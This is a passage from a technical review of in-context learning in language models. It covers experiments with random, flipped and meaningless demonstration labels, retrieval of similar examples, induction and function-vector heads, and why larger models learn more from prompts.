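P(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = P(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

When a model only recognizes the task, the demonstrations' inputs and labels both affect its prediction, but it makes no difference which label goes with which input. In task learning, the model uses how the inputs and labels are paired.

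Task recognition is enough for classifying sentiment, because the label "positive" already has its usual meaning. It doesn't help when a company sorts its mail into "queue 1" and "queue 2" by its own rule, because only the examples contain that rule.

### Three ways to change the labels

Researchers separate the two abilities by changing the labels in the demonstrations. They can pick each label at random from the allowed labels, flip every label, or consistently replace the labels with meaningless ones, such as "Foo" for positive and "Bar" for negative.

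The table shows what to expect on a balanced two-label task from a model that scores 90% when its examples are labelled correctly. The evaluator scores answers against the true labels of the test reviews, except in the last row, where "Foo" counts as the right answer for a positive review.

| Labels in the demonstrations | "A warm, funny film" becomes | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
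| Correct | positive | 90% | 90% |
| Random | positive or negative | 90% | about 50% |
| Flipped | negative | 90% | 10% |
| Meaningless | Foo | 50% | 90% |

With flipped labels, a low score is therefore the sign of learning. Real models usually fall somewhere between the two columns.

### The dispute over random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, usually with 16 demonstrations. They used both direct scoring, the ordinary likelihood method, and channel scoring, which reverses it by comparing the probability of the input given each label. Replacing the demonstrations' correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification tasks.

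Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. With direct scoring, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points more than using random labels from the right set. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested. The models seemed to depend more on the label set and the right kind of text than on correct pairings of inputs and labels.

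Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, disputed this. They varied the share of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × s

The slope β₁ was 0.309 for the 6-billion-parameter base model GPT-J and 0.300 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Performance therefore fell by about 30 points when the labels went from all correct to all wrong. Random labels on a two-label task are still right about half the time, so at the same slope they would lower performance by about 15 points, several times the average drop that Min and colleagues reported.

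Differences in experimental setup explain much of the disagreement. Yoo and colleagues measured accuracy on 17 datasets using direct scoring, while the result they contrasted with their own came from macro-F1 on five datasets using channel scoring. They found that channel scoring made models less sensitive to wrong labels. They also found that the slope varied widely between tasks, from slightly below zero to 0.815, which averages conceal.

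The choice of metric matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose 90% of the posts in a hate-speech dataset are harmless, and a model always repeats the majority label in its prompt. It answers "harmless" every time and gets 90% accuracy when the prompt labels are correct, but answers "hateful" every time and gets 10% when they are all flipped. Its accuracy drops by 80 points even though it never connected a post with a label. Its macro-F1 drops by only 38 points, from 0.47 to 0.09.

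Yoo and colleagues report an equally large gap, about 80 points, for GPT-J on a real hate-speech dataset. They suspected that the changing mix of labels was partly responsible, so they repeated the test on imbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX. Copying the majority label can't explain these slopes, so the models seem to use the input-label pairs.

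It is harder to say the same of smaller models. Random labels can't make a model worse if it is already guessing, and Yoo and colleagues found that the tasks with slopes below 0.1 were ones the models could hardly do. Min and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that GPT-2 Large, the only ordinary base model under 3 billion parameters in their study, was not significantly better than guessing on many datasets with direct scoring. The small effect of random labels on its performance is therefore poor evidence that it recognised the task.

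MetaICL, the same 774-million-parameter GPT-2 trained further on many tasks presented as demonstrations, gives better evidence. With channel scoring, it was the best classifier among the models under 13 billion parameters, so its answers were better than chance. Yet giving the demonstrations random labels lowered its score by less than one point. A small model can evidently classify fairly well without using the pairing of inputs and labels.

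Yoo and colleagues also compared five model sizes, from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL to the largest GPT-3. Sensitivity to wrong labels increased with model size up to about 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, while accuracy with correct labels kept rising.

### Flipped labels and "Foo" and "Bar"

Flipped labels and meaningless labels still give a model a consistent rule to learn, but random labels don't. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested flipped and meaningless labels on five model families, GPT-3, InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The GPT-3 models range from about 350 million to 175 billion parameters, while the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models are not public. Google's PaLM has 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM is its instruction-tuned version. Each prompt normally had 16 demonstrations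 per label, and each dataset had 100 test items.

Flipping all the labels in the examples barely changed the smaller models' answers. But the accuracy of text-davinci-002, the strongest InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, not far from the 9.7% that a perfect reversal would give. PaLM models fell as low as 31%. No Flan-PaLM model did worse than random guessing, so instruction tuning seems to have made the models rely more on the labels' ordinary meanings.

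Wei and colleagues count every GPT-3 model as small, even the one with 175 billion parameters. Only the two smallest, with about 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, are small in the sense used here. With all labels flipped, the GPT-3 models' accuracy dropped to about chance but no further. The largest model's failure suggests that size isn't sufficient and that training matters too. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still treats small models' inability to flip their labels as something to explain.

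Meaningless labels are easier to follow, because the model doesn't have to act against what a word means. Small models still lost much more accuracy than large ones when "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the natural labels, and extra demonstrations helped them less. The result depended heavily on the task:

- On the entailment task RTE, PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion. The largest Codex model scored over 80%, while the two smaller ones were near chance.
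- On sentiment, subjectivity, question types and financial news, even the small models could beat guessing without many examples.

A model can succeed with "Foo" and "Bar" without learning what sentiment is, though. It may already be able to distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and learn from the examples only that "Foo" means favourable. Pan and colleagues point out that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

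A test with numbers gets around this problem. Wei and colleagues made up inputs of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 and labelled each according to whether it fell above or below a hidden threshold:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₆x₁₆ > t

The prompt contained 16 examples from each side of the threshold t, but not t itself or the weights a₁ to a₁₆. This particular rule could not have appeared in the pre-training data, and the numbers in the examples have no meaning from which the model could infer it.

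The largest Codex model scored 69%, 19 points above chance, while the smaller ones beat chance by at most 9 points. With only 100 test items, a 9-point lead could easily be luck, especially for the best of several models, but a 19-point lead almost certainly isn't. A score of 69% is still modest, though even a good learning algorithm would make mistakes when estimating 16 weights from 32 examples. Because the sizes of the Codex models are unknown, we can't infer from this result how large a model has to be to learn the rule.

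### Recognition and learning below 3 billion parameters

Pan and colleagues have more data on models that are small by the standard used here. They averaged results over 16 classification datasets, and their models included GPT-3 with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters and OPT with 350 million and 2.7 billion.

Even the smallest models showed task recognition. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points and the OPT model of the same size by about 5. These scores stayed roughly flat as the models grew and as the number of demonstrations rose to 32.

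The results for task learning were different. With numbers in place of the natural labels, small models scored about the same however many demonstrations they saw. The 66-billion-parameter OPT and the largest GPT-3 could match their scores with correct natural labels after seeing 16 demonstrations. Extra examples mainly help a model that can learn from how inputs are paired with labels, which may be why adding demonstrations often does little for small models.

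Pan and colleagues' conclusion that small models cannot do task learning is probably too strong. Their averages combine easy and hard tasks, and accuracy with meaningless labels rose more steeply with size on sentiment than on entailment. Wei and colleagues found that small models did better than guessing on several of the easier tasks. Pan and colleagues also left phrases such as "The sentiment is" out of the prompts with meaningless labels, so some of the accuracy that small models lost may come from removing that hint rather than from the new labels.

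Size may not be the only obstacle. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the ability to recognise a familiar task and the ability to learn a task from the examples compete during pre-training. The stronger the competition, the worse the model's few-shot performance. An adaptive combination of two small models outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

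### When correct demonstrations hurt

If a model takes more from demonstrations than the rule they illustrate, correct examples could also mislead it. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, using film-review sentences from SST-2. They edited a review to change its sentiment and updated the label to match, so both versions were correct examples. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, and changing "can" to "can't" makes it negative.

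Each prompt had 32 demonstrations. The percentages in the results are the share of demonstrations the researchers replaced with edited versions, so every label in the prompt is correct even at 100%. All the models were instruction-tuned or chat versions and could output only a permitted label. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 100 random runs. In the last two columns, the researchers also edited the test reviews.

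| Model | No demonstrations | 0% edited | 50% edited | 100% edited | Edited test, 0% edited | Edited test, 100% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 92.1 | 47.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 90.8 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 80.2 | 99.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 41.4 | 84.8 |
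| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 92.1 | 39.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

The "E" in E2B stands for "effective", and the model's full parameter count is higher than 2 billion.

On ordinary reviews, replacing half the demonstrations barely lowered scores. Replacing all of them lowered Gemma 4 E2B's score by about 17 points, to well below its score with no demonstrations, but did not affect the 31-billion-parameter version. Qwen2.5 3B lost only about 5 points and still did better than without demonstrations. Size did not fully predict the drop, since Llama 3.1 8B fell more than any other model in the table, from 98.9% to 66.0%.

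The damage came from the content of the edited reviews. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the demonstrations' inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", Gemma 4 E2B scored 100% and Qwen3.5 2B 99.5%. Their explanation is that the small models wrongly learn from the many examples with "can't" that reversal is part of the rule, and then apply it to reviews that contain no negation.

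Such a lesson ought to help on edited test reviews, where negation does reverse the sentiment. It did help Qwen2.5 3B and most of the larger models. But accuracy fell to 28.8% for Gemma 4 E2B and 15.8% for Qwen3.5 2B, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so their errors must have been systematic. The explanation doesn't predict that 32 correct examples of the same kind of review would make these two models worse.

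The position of the edited reviews also mattered, but not in the way recency bias would suggest. When half the demonstrations were edited, Qwen2.5 3B scored 89.0% with the edited ones first and 96.2% with them last, whereas Llama 2 7B did worst with them last.

Changing the demonstrations did less harm on reasoning tasks. In ProverQA, a set of logic problems, Qiu and colleagues added distracting facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises without changing any answers. Gemma 4 E2B's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 70.2% on the medium problems but did not fall on the easy or hard ones. Qwen3.5 2B's accuracy did not fall at any level.

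### Choosing examples that resemble the input

An example that resembles the new input should be more useful than a random one. Retrieval finds such examples automatically by searching a labelled pool for the closest matches to each input. Retrieval can greatly raise a small model's accuracy, but much of the gain may come from the model copying the matches' labels.

*In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on photographs of wounds. A separate network called CLIP converted every image into a vector. For each test image, the researchers put the ten labelled images with the closest vectors into the prompt. The main dataset had ten classes, such as burns and bruises, with 1,219 labelled images to search and 250 test images.

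They also ran a control with no language model. The ten retrieved images vote for their own labels, with more weight for closer matches:

vote = argmax over labels c of Σ s(q, i), summed over the retrieved images i with label c

Here s(q, i) is the similarity between the new image q and the retrieved image i. This vote was right for 70.8% of the test images. In the table, "kept" is the share of the vote's correct answers that the model also got right, and "rescued" is the share of the vote's errors that the model corrected. All figures are percentages.

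| Model | No examples | Ten random | Ten retrieved | Kept | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 12.8 | 19.6 | 32.8 | 36.2 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 28.0 | 32.4 | 70.4 | 85.3 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 30.4 | 33.2 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 30.1 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30.8 | 39.2 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 54.4 | 64.0 | 83.6 | 93.8 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 58.0 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 96.0 | 61.6 |

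Random examples added 3 to 10 points, while retrieved ones more than doubled the accuracy of Qwen3.5 2B. If the classes were equally common, ten random images would include no image from the right class 35% of the time. Retrieved images usually include the right class, often more than once, and leave out many of the wrong ones, so the model has to choose between a few plausible labels instead of learning a rule that covers all ten classes.

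Retrieval also helps small models because they tend to repeat the most common label in the prompt. Doing so is useless when the examples are random, but that label is usually correct when the examples are retrieved. A model could then score close to 70% on these images without comparing any of them.

Qwen3.5 2B shows how far copying might go. Its accuracy with retrieved examples breaks down as

0.708 × 0.853 + 0.292 × 0.342 ≈ 0.704

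This is almost exactly the vote's score, so adding the language model to the search did not improve accuracy. Out of 250 images, the model corrected 25 of the vote's errors and got wrong 26 that the vote had got right. The two agreed on only 72% of the images, so the model was not just reproducing the vote. But 93% of its answers matched the label of some retrieved image, so some of its corrections could still be copies of a less common label.

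The other small models did worse than the vote, by 16 points for Ministral 3 3B and 38 for Qwen3.5 0.8B. The smallest model chose a label that appeared among its ten examples only 61% of the time, so copying more faithfully would have improved its score. The 9- and 27-billion-parameter Qwen models beat the vote by 13 and 15 points. Copying the majority can't explain their results, because they kept nearly all the vote's correct answers and corrected most of its errors.

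Choosing examples that were similar to the new image but less similar to one another raised Qwen3.5 2B's score to 74.8%. On a harder dataset with nine classes, the same model scored 53.3% with the ordinary retrieved examples, compared with 46.7% for the vote. That test had only 90 images, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These multimodal models classified photographs, so the figures may not apply to text. The models were also compressed to fit on a laptop, the Qwen models more heavily than the small Gemma and Ministral ones, so comparisons between families are unreliable. The results also depend partly on CLIP, which was used to determine which wounds look alike.

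For text, the benefit of retrieval probably depends on whether similar inputs tend to share a label. Two reviews that call a film dull usually do, but two sentence pairs about the same event may not, because one pair can be an entailment and the other a contradiction. Retrieval might therefore improve GaMS 1B's results on SI-NLI less than it improved the classification of wound photographs. Vreš and colleagues drew their demonstrations at random, so their results don't show whether this is true. Any future test should compare the model with a vote among the retrieved examples' labels, since accuracy alone can't show whether the model learned from the examples or copied their labels.

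## Why would a larger network learn better from the prompt?

A larger network can learn more of the rare patterns in its training text, and following a labelling rule that appears only in the prompt is probably one of them. Copying a label takes much less capacity, and even tiny models can do it. Size is only part of the explanation, because some models with under 2 billion parameters combine information from a prompt better than a 12-billion-parameter model that was trained differently.

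### How a label travels through the network

Most current language models, including GaMS, are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads that move information between positions in the text. At each token, an attention head gives every earlier token a weight and brings over a mixture of information from those with the highest weights.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. This takes two heads in different layers. The first stores, at each token, a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head, uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier A and raises its probability. The smallest transformer that can do this has two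 layers.

In the film-review prompt, "Sentiment:" appears four times before the end, followed by "negative", "positive", "positive" and "negative". An induction head at the final colon would attend to those four labels and make "positive" and "negative" more likely than, say, "I". This would give the model the answer format and the label set. But if the head weighted all four labels equally, it would favour neither word. With the same weighting, three positive examples and one negative would favour "positive", which would produce majority-label bias.

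Olsson and colleagues suggest that some induction heads match similar text as well as identical text. Such a head could give more weight to the labels of reviews that resemble the new one, like the weighted vote among retrieved wound photographs. For this to work, the label token has to hold information about the review before it.

Several studies have found signs of this. Put together, they suggest the following route for the film-review prompt, although they examined different models and prompts:

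1. Attention heads collect the opinion in each review. In GPT-2, some heads gather it at an intermediate token, as *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found for short film reviews, where the collecting point was the word "movie".
2. Other heads write this information into the label that follows. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) found that label words gather information from the demonstrations in the shallow layers. In a prompt with twelve demonstrations, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced this step to about twenty heads in the middle layers.
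3. At the final colon, heads in deeper layers read the labels and use what they hold to form the prediction.
4. About two dozen heads push against the label that appeared most recently.

The last step would counteract recency bias. Showing that small models have this bias because they lack such heads would require comparing models of different sizes.

### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

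A network could also infer the task once and pass on a compact summary of it, without copying any label. Function-vector heads seem to do this. Their outputs carry the summary, which for the film reviews would be something like "give the sentiment of this text". Adding the summary to a model's internal state can make it perform the task even when its prompt has no useful demonstrations.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, put the head's average output back in, and measured how much more likely the right answer became:

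score = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

Next they disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with an average over all the tasks, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. At 70 million parameters, disabling either kind had about the same effect. In larger models, disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more, and the difference grew with model size.

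Some heads score highly for both kinds of behaviour, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test without disabling the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random ones.

This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in models of every size. But the two teams measured in-context learning differently. Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. A head that copies names and phrases from earlier in the text makes later tokens easier to predict, even if it doesn't help with a labelling task. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure on models with at least 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads. Olsson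 and colleagues also had strong causal evidence only for small models, and described their evidence for large ones as correlational.

Small models seem to have at least some function-vector heads. Function-vector scores showed no clear trend with model size, and the strongest heads in Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B scored markedly higher than those in most other models. Pythia 70M had very low scores and may be too small to develop these heads. But having them isn't enough for good few-shot performance, since four demonstrations barely raised Pythia 1B's average in Muckatira and colleagues' tests.

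The two kinds of head also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed gradually, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that learning to copy helps the model develop the more complex mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

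Copying may develop more slowly when the context is longer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*).

### From copying an example to combining two rules

An ordinary few-shot test can't distinguish copying from following a rule when both give the same answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which the answers differ. The prompt below has the same structure as theirs, with different invented words:

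```
small tiv = tiv-ka
big rop = rop-esh
one lum = lum-do
many sed = sed-ri
small one fap = fap-ka-do
small many gur = gur-ka-ri
big one nim = nim-esh-do
big many hol =
```

"Big" adds "-esh" and "many" adds "-ri", so the answer is "hol-esh-ri". A model that copies the endings from the nearest example, "big one", writes "hol-esh-do". Every prompt has new words and endings, so a model can't have memorised the answer.

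Yang and colleagues tested 17 models. In the table, the copied answer's share is its probability divided by the combined probability of the copied and correct answers. The next column shows how often the model rated the correct answer the most likely of four options, where guessing would give 25%. The last column shows how often the model wrote the correct answer without being given options. All figures are percentages.

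| Model | Copied answer's share | Correct answer ranked first | Correct answer written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 75 | 5 | 1 |
| Pythia 12B | 80 | 7 | 3 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58 | 11 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21 | 69 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 86 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 83 | 57 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50 | 34 | 6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9 | 86 | 43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 100 | 93 |

Larger models did much better within the Qwen and OLMo families, but size predicted performance poorly across families. Qwen3 1.7B usually ranked the correct answer first, while Pythia 12B hardly ever did. This could be partly because the Pythia models were trained on far less text than most newer models.

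Even the models that copied had some of the information they needed to answer correctly. When Yang and colleagues stopped Pythia 2.8B from attending to the nearest example's second ending, it favoured the correct answer over the copied one. But when training almost eliminated certain heads' attention to that ending in SmolLM2-360M, the model still wrote no correct answers.

Yang and colleagues used saved versions of OLMo-2 7B to find when different parts of the skill appeared during training. They fitted a curve to each score and recorded when the curve crossed a chosen threshold.

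| What the model could do | Threshold | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Begin the answer with the right invented word | 85% | 11 billion |
| Give the right ending for the first attribute | 70% | 76 billion |
| Write a combination shown in the prompt | 50% | 224 billion |
| Give the right ending for the second attribute | 70% | 338 billion |
| Pick an unseen combination from four options | 25% | 1,464 billion |
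| Write an unseen combination | 15% | 3,586 billion |

The model therefore learned to copy a word from the prompt more than a hundred times earlier than it learned to handle an unseen combination. Between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens, the word "many" in the question also began to affect the model's preference more than the nearest example did. Accuracy was still no better than chance at that point, so this progress would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

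The thresholds for choosing and writing differ, so the last two dates don't show that choosing is easier. The threshold for choosing is the score expected from guessing, while the threshold for writing is 15% correct, which a model would almost never reach by guessing. When Yang and colleagues replaced the word endings with short codes, the order reversed. Writing crossed its threshold at 131 billion tokens and choosing at 143 billion. Both dates also came more than a trillion tokens earlier, so they depend heavily on the form of the task.

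Smaller models may not learn on the same schedule as a 7-billion-parameter model. Pythia 1.4B reached only three of the six thresholds by the end of its training. But a small network can learn the skill if its training text requires it. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B on text that was 3% documents that defined endings and then required combinations. After 50 million tokens, only about 1.5 million of them from these documents, the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time, up from almost never, and by the end of this training it was nearly always correct.

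This skill didn't spread far beyond the format of the training documents. For labelling tasks, a different kind of training worked better. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite real passages as short exercises, each of which defined a label, term or rule and asked a question that depended on it. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and tested it on classification with made-up labels. It was more accurate than a model fine-tuned on the original passages, by 17.6 points on TREC's question types, 17.2 on DBpedia topics and 3.7 on Yahoo topics. The exercises included none of these datasets. The model still failed the word-ending task, and its scores on a set of relational reasoning tests fell by a few points.

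Ordinary passages that happened to define a term and then use it had no such effect on the word-ending task. The effect seems to depend on how often the training text makes the model use a definition to produce an answer.

### Why small networks forget rare tasks

If useful practice is rare in ordinary text, a large network may benefit more from the little there is. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, make a general argument of this kind. They start from a common formula for a model's loss:

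L(N, D) = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other symbols are positive constants. More data shrinks the last term towards zero, but the term A / N^α remains. A small model's loss therefore has a lower limit that more of the same data can't remove, and a large enough model can get below that limit with finite data.

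The formula doesn't show which parts of the data a small model fails to learn. To find out, Huang and colleagues analysed a simple network that learns a mixture of regression tasks. Each task has several features, and each feature has a utility:

utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature reduces that task's error

A network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the highest utility. As an invented example, suppose a common task makes up 90% of the training data and has three features, which reduce its error by 1, 0.5 and 0.2. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature, which reduces its error by 1.

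| Share of data from the rare task | Utilities of the common task's features | Utility of the rare task's feature | Kept with room for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90, 0.45, 0.18 | 0.10 | all three common features |
| 20% | 0.80, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.20 | two common features and the rare one |

With the original data, only a network with room for four features learns the rare task. Doubling the rare task's share of the data lets the smaller network learn it too, but that network then no longer learns the least useful common feature.

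Each batch of training text changes the network's weights, and a batch that contains the rare task moves them slightly towards a solution. In a small network, later batches of common tasks change the same weights and undo this progress before the rare task returns. A large network has already learned the common tasks well, so those batches change its weights very little, and it keeps what it learned from the rare task.

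Huang and colleagues tested this on real language models by training OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two artificial tasks. Each example consisted of two arbitrary tokens and a label. In one task, the label depended on which token came first in a hidden order. In the other, the label was the result of modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The tokens had no useful meaning for either task, so a model had to discover the structure from the examples. The researchers kept half of each task's 10,000 examples for testing.

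The rarest version of a task appeared about once every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the infrequent tasks, and they hadn't just memorised the answers, because they correctly answered examples that hadn't appeared in training. Smaller models could also learn tasks that appeared more often.

The spacing of the examples also mattered. Huang and colleagues inserted either one example of the comparison task in every batch or a group of N examples every N batches, with N up to 100. The total number of examples stayed the same, but wide gaps led to a higher loss. This is good evidence for forgetting, since the gaps should have raised the loss less if the model had retained everything.

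They also compared the weight changes caused by ordinary text with those that would improve the comparison task, in the neurons most involved in that task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the two often overlapped. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely between batches. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost zero, so ordinary text rarely disturbed what the model had learned about the task.

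Raising a task's frequency can therefore sometimes substitute for adding parameters, and Huang and colleagues suggest it might be more efficient. The results from SmolLM2-1.7B fit this well, because a small amount of concentrated training taught the model something its ordinary training had not. The GaMS3 team's idea of adding few-shot tasks to their instruction data follows the same logic.

The link to in-context learning is an inference, because the models in Huang and colleagues' experiment stored the two artificial tasks in their weights rather than learning them from a prompt. To apply the argument to few-shot classification, we have to assume that using labelled demonstrations is a rare and fairly complex skill in the training data. This is plausible, because labels contribute very little to the training loss even in a few-shot prompt, and most web text contains no such prompts. Huang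 and colleagues note that they didn't test larger models or very long training, and that limits on what a network can represent may also matter.

### Parameters, depth and training data

A comparison between a 1-billion and a 3-billion-parameter model usually changes several things at once. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, separated some of them by building networks in three ways:

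- A standard model has all its layers from the start.
- A grown model starts with four layers and repeatedly duplicates a block of four during training. The copies then train separately, so it ends up with the same depth and number of parameters as the standard model.
- A looped model runs one block of layers twice, so it has the same depth with fewer parameters.

All models of the same size trained on the same data. The table shows average accuracy in percent on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, with five demonstrations and likelihood scoring. Guessing would average about 34%. Kapl and colleagues tried two ways of growing the smaller models, and the table shows results for the better method. The sizes listed are those of the standard models and of the grown models once they finished growing.

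| Size | Layers | Training tokens | Standard | Grown | Looped (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | 32 | 210 billion | 54.7 | 57.1 | 54.2 (244M) |
| 1.7B | 24 | 419 billion | 63.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 (1.17B) |
| 3B | 36 | 100 billion | 61.3 | 62.9 | 60.5 (2.45B) |

The standard 3B model scored lower than the 1.7B one despite having more parameters and layers. It was trained on about 33 tokens per parameter, compared with 247 for the smaller model. This difference probably explains much of the gap in scores, but the 3B models also used a different mixture of data, a different vocabulary and longer contexts.

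Depth doesn't explain the scores either, since the 360M model has more layers than the 1.7B one. At 1.7B, the looped model matched the standard model with about two thirds of the parameters. The grown models beat the standard ones at all three sizes, with no more parameters and 22–26% less training computation. Each result comes from a single training run, so a difference of one or two points at one size could be chance, but an advantage at all three is less likely to be.

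These benchmark scores reflect both what a model already knows and what it learns from its five demonstrations. Kapl and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations on the GSM8K word problems, which shows more clearly how much the models learn from them. At 3B, the grown model's lead over the standard model widened with more demonstrations and reached about 7 points with eight, while the looped model's lead almost disappeared. On other tasks, the grown model beat the standard model at both multiple choice and generation, while the looped model's advantage was mostly in generation. A change to the network can therefore help one kind of task more than the other, even with the same training data.

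In all three 3B models, disabling attention heads confirmed Yin and Steinhardt's main result that few-shot performance depends most on function-vector heads. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard model. In the grown model, the twelve strongest induction heads came from only four heads in the original four-layer network, so duplicating layers had spread an early copying mechanism through the model.

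Kapl and colleagues also trained much smaller networks to label images of handwritten characters. When each character always had the same label, a network could either find the answer among the examples in the prompt or memorise the label in its weights. The networks first learned to use the examples, then got worse at it as they memorised more. The standard 12-layer network ended up better at memorising than the grown network but worse at using the examples. The grown network's scores were close to those of a standard four-layer network. Extra layers can therefore favour memorisation over learning from the prompt. When the labels changed in every sequence, memorisation was useless and all the networks reached almost 100%.

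### Why larger models may also pick up more noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer a theoretical reason why a larger model can follow the examples in its prompt more closely and also be more easily misled by them. They analysed a network with one attention layer that learns to predict numbers from such examples. They defined its size as r, the number of independent directions in the input that its attention can use.

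The best small network keeps the r directions that vary most in its training data and ignores the rest. This resembles Huang and colleagues' result, in which a narrow network keeps the features with the highest utility. Shi and colleagues then calculated the expected error on a new prompt with M demonstrations. If the network has had long enough training prompts,

error ≈ missed + [(r + 1) × kept + r × missed + r × σ²] / M

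"Kept" is the strength of the signal in the directions the network uses, "missed" is the strength of the signal in the others, and σ² is the amount of random noise in the demonstrations' labels. A larger r reduces the missed signal, but the network then has to estimate more quantities from the same M demonstrations, so it picks up more noise.

As an illustration, suppose the signal has strength 4 in the first direction, 1 in the second and 0.1 in the third, and the prompt has 16 demonstrations.

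| Directions used (r) | Error with clean labels | Error with noisy labels (σ² = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 4.28 |

With clean labels, the middle-sized network does best because the second direction is worth learning and the third isn't. With noisy labels, the smallest network does best.

Shi and colleagues found the same trade-off in a classification task where each label depends on two hidden features. They measured a network's size by its number of attention heads. In one example, a four-head network and an eight-head network both capture the useful signal, but the four-head network picks up half as much noise.

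The theory fits the finding that flipping labels changes the answers of large models more than those of small ones. Shi and colleagues also inserted irrelevant sentences into sentiment prompts and found that Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the relevant text, while the 70B version attended to both. But small models aren't always more robust. Qiu and colleagues' edited reviews badly misled some of them. Those reviews weren't random noise, and a small model may learn the wrong pattern from them because it can't represent the right one.

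### What a simplified classifier can explain

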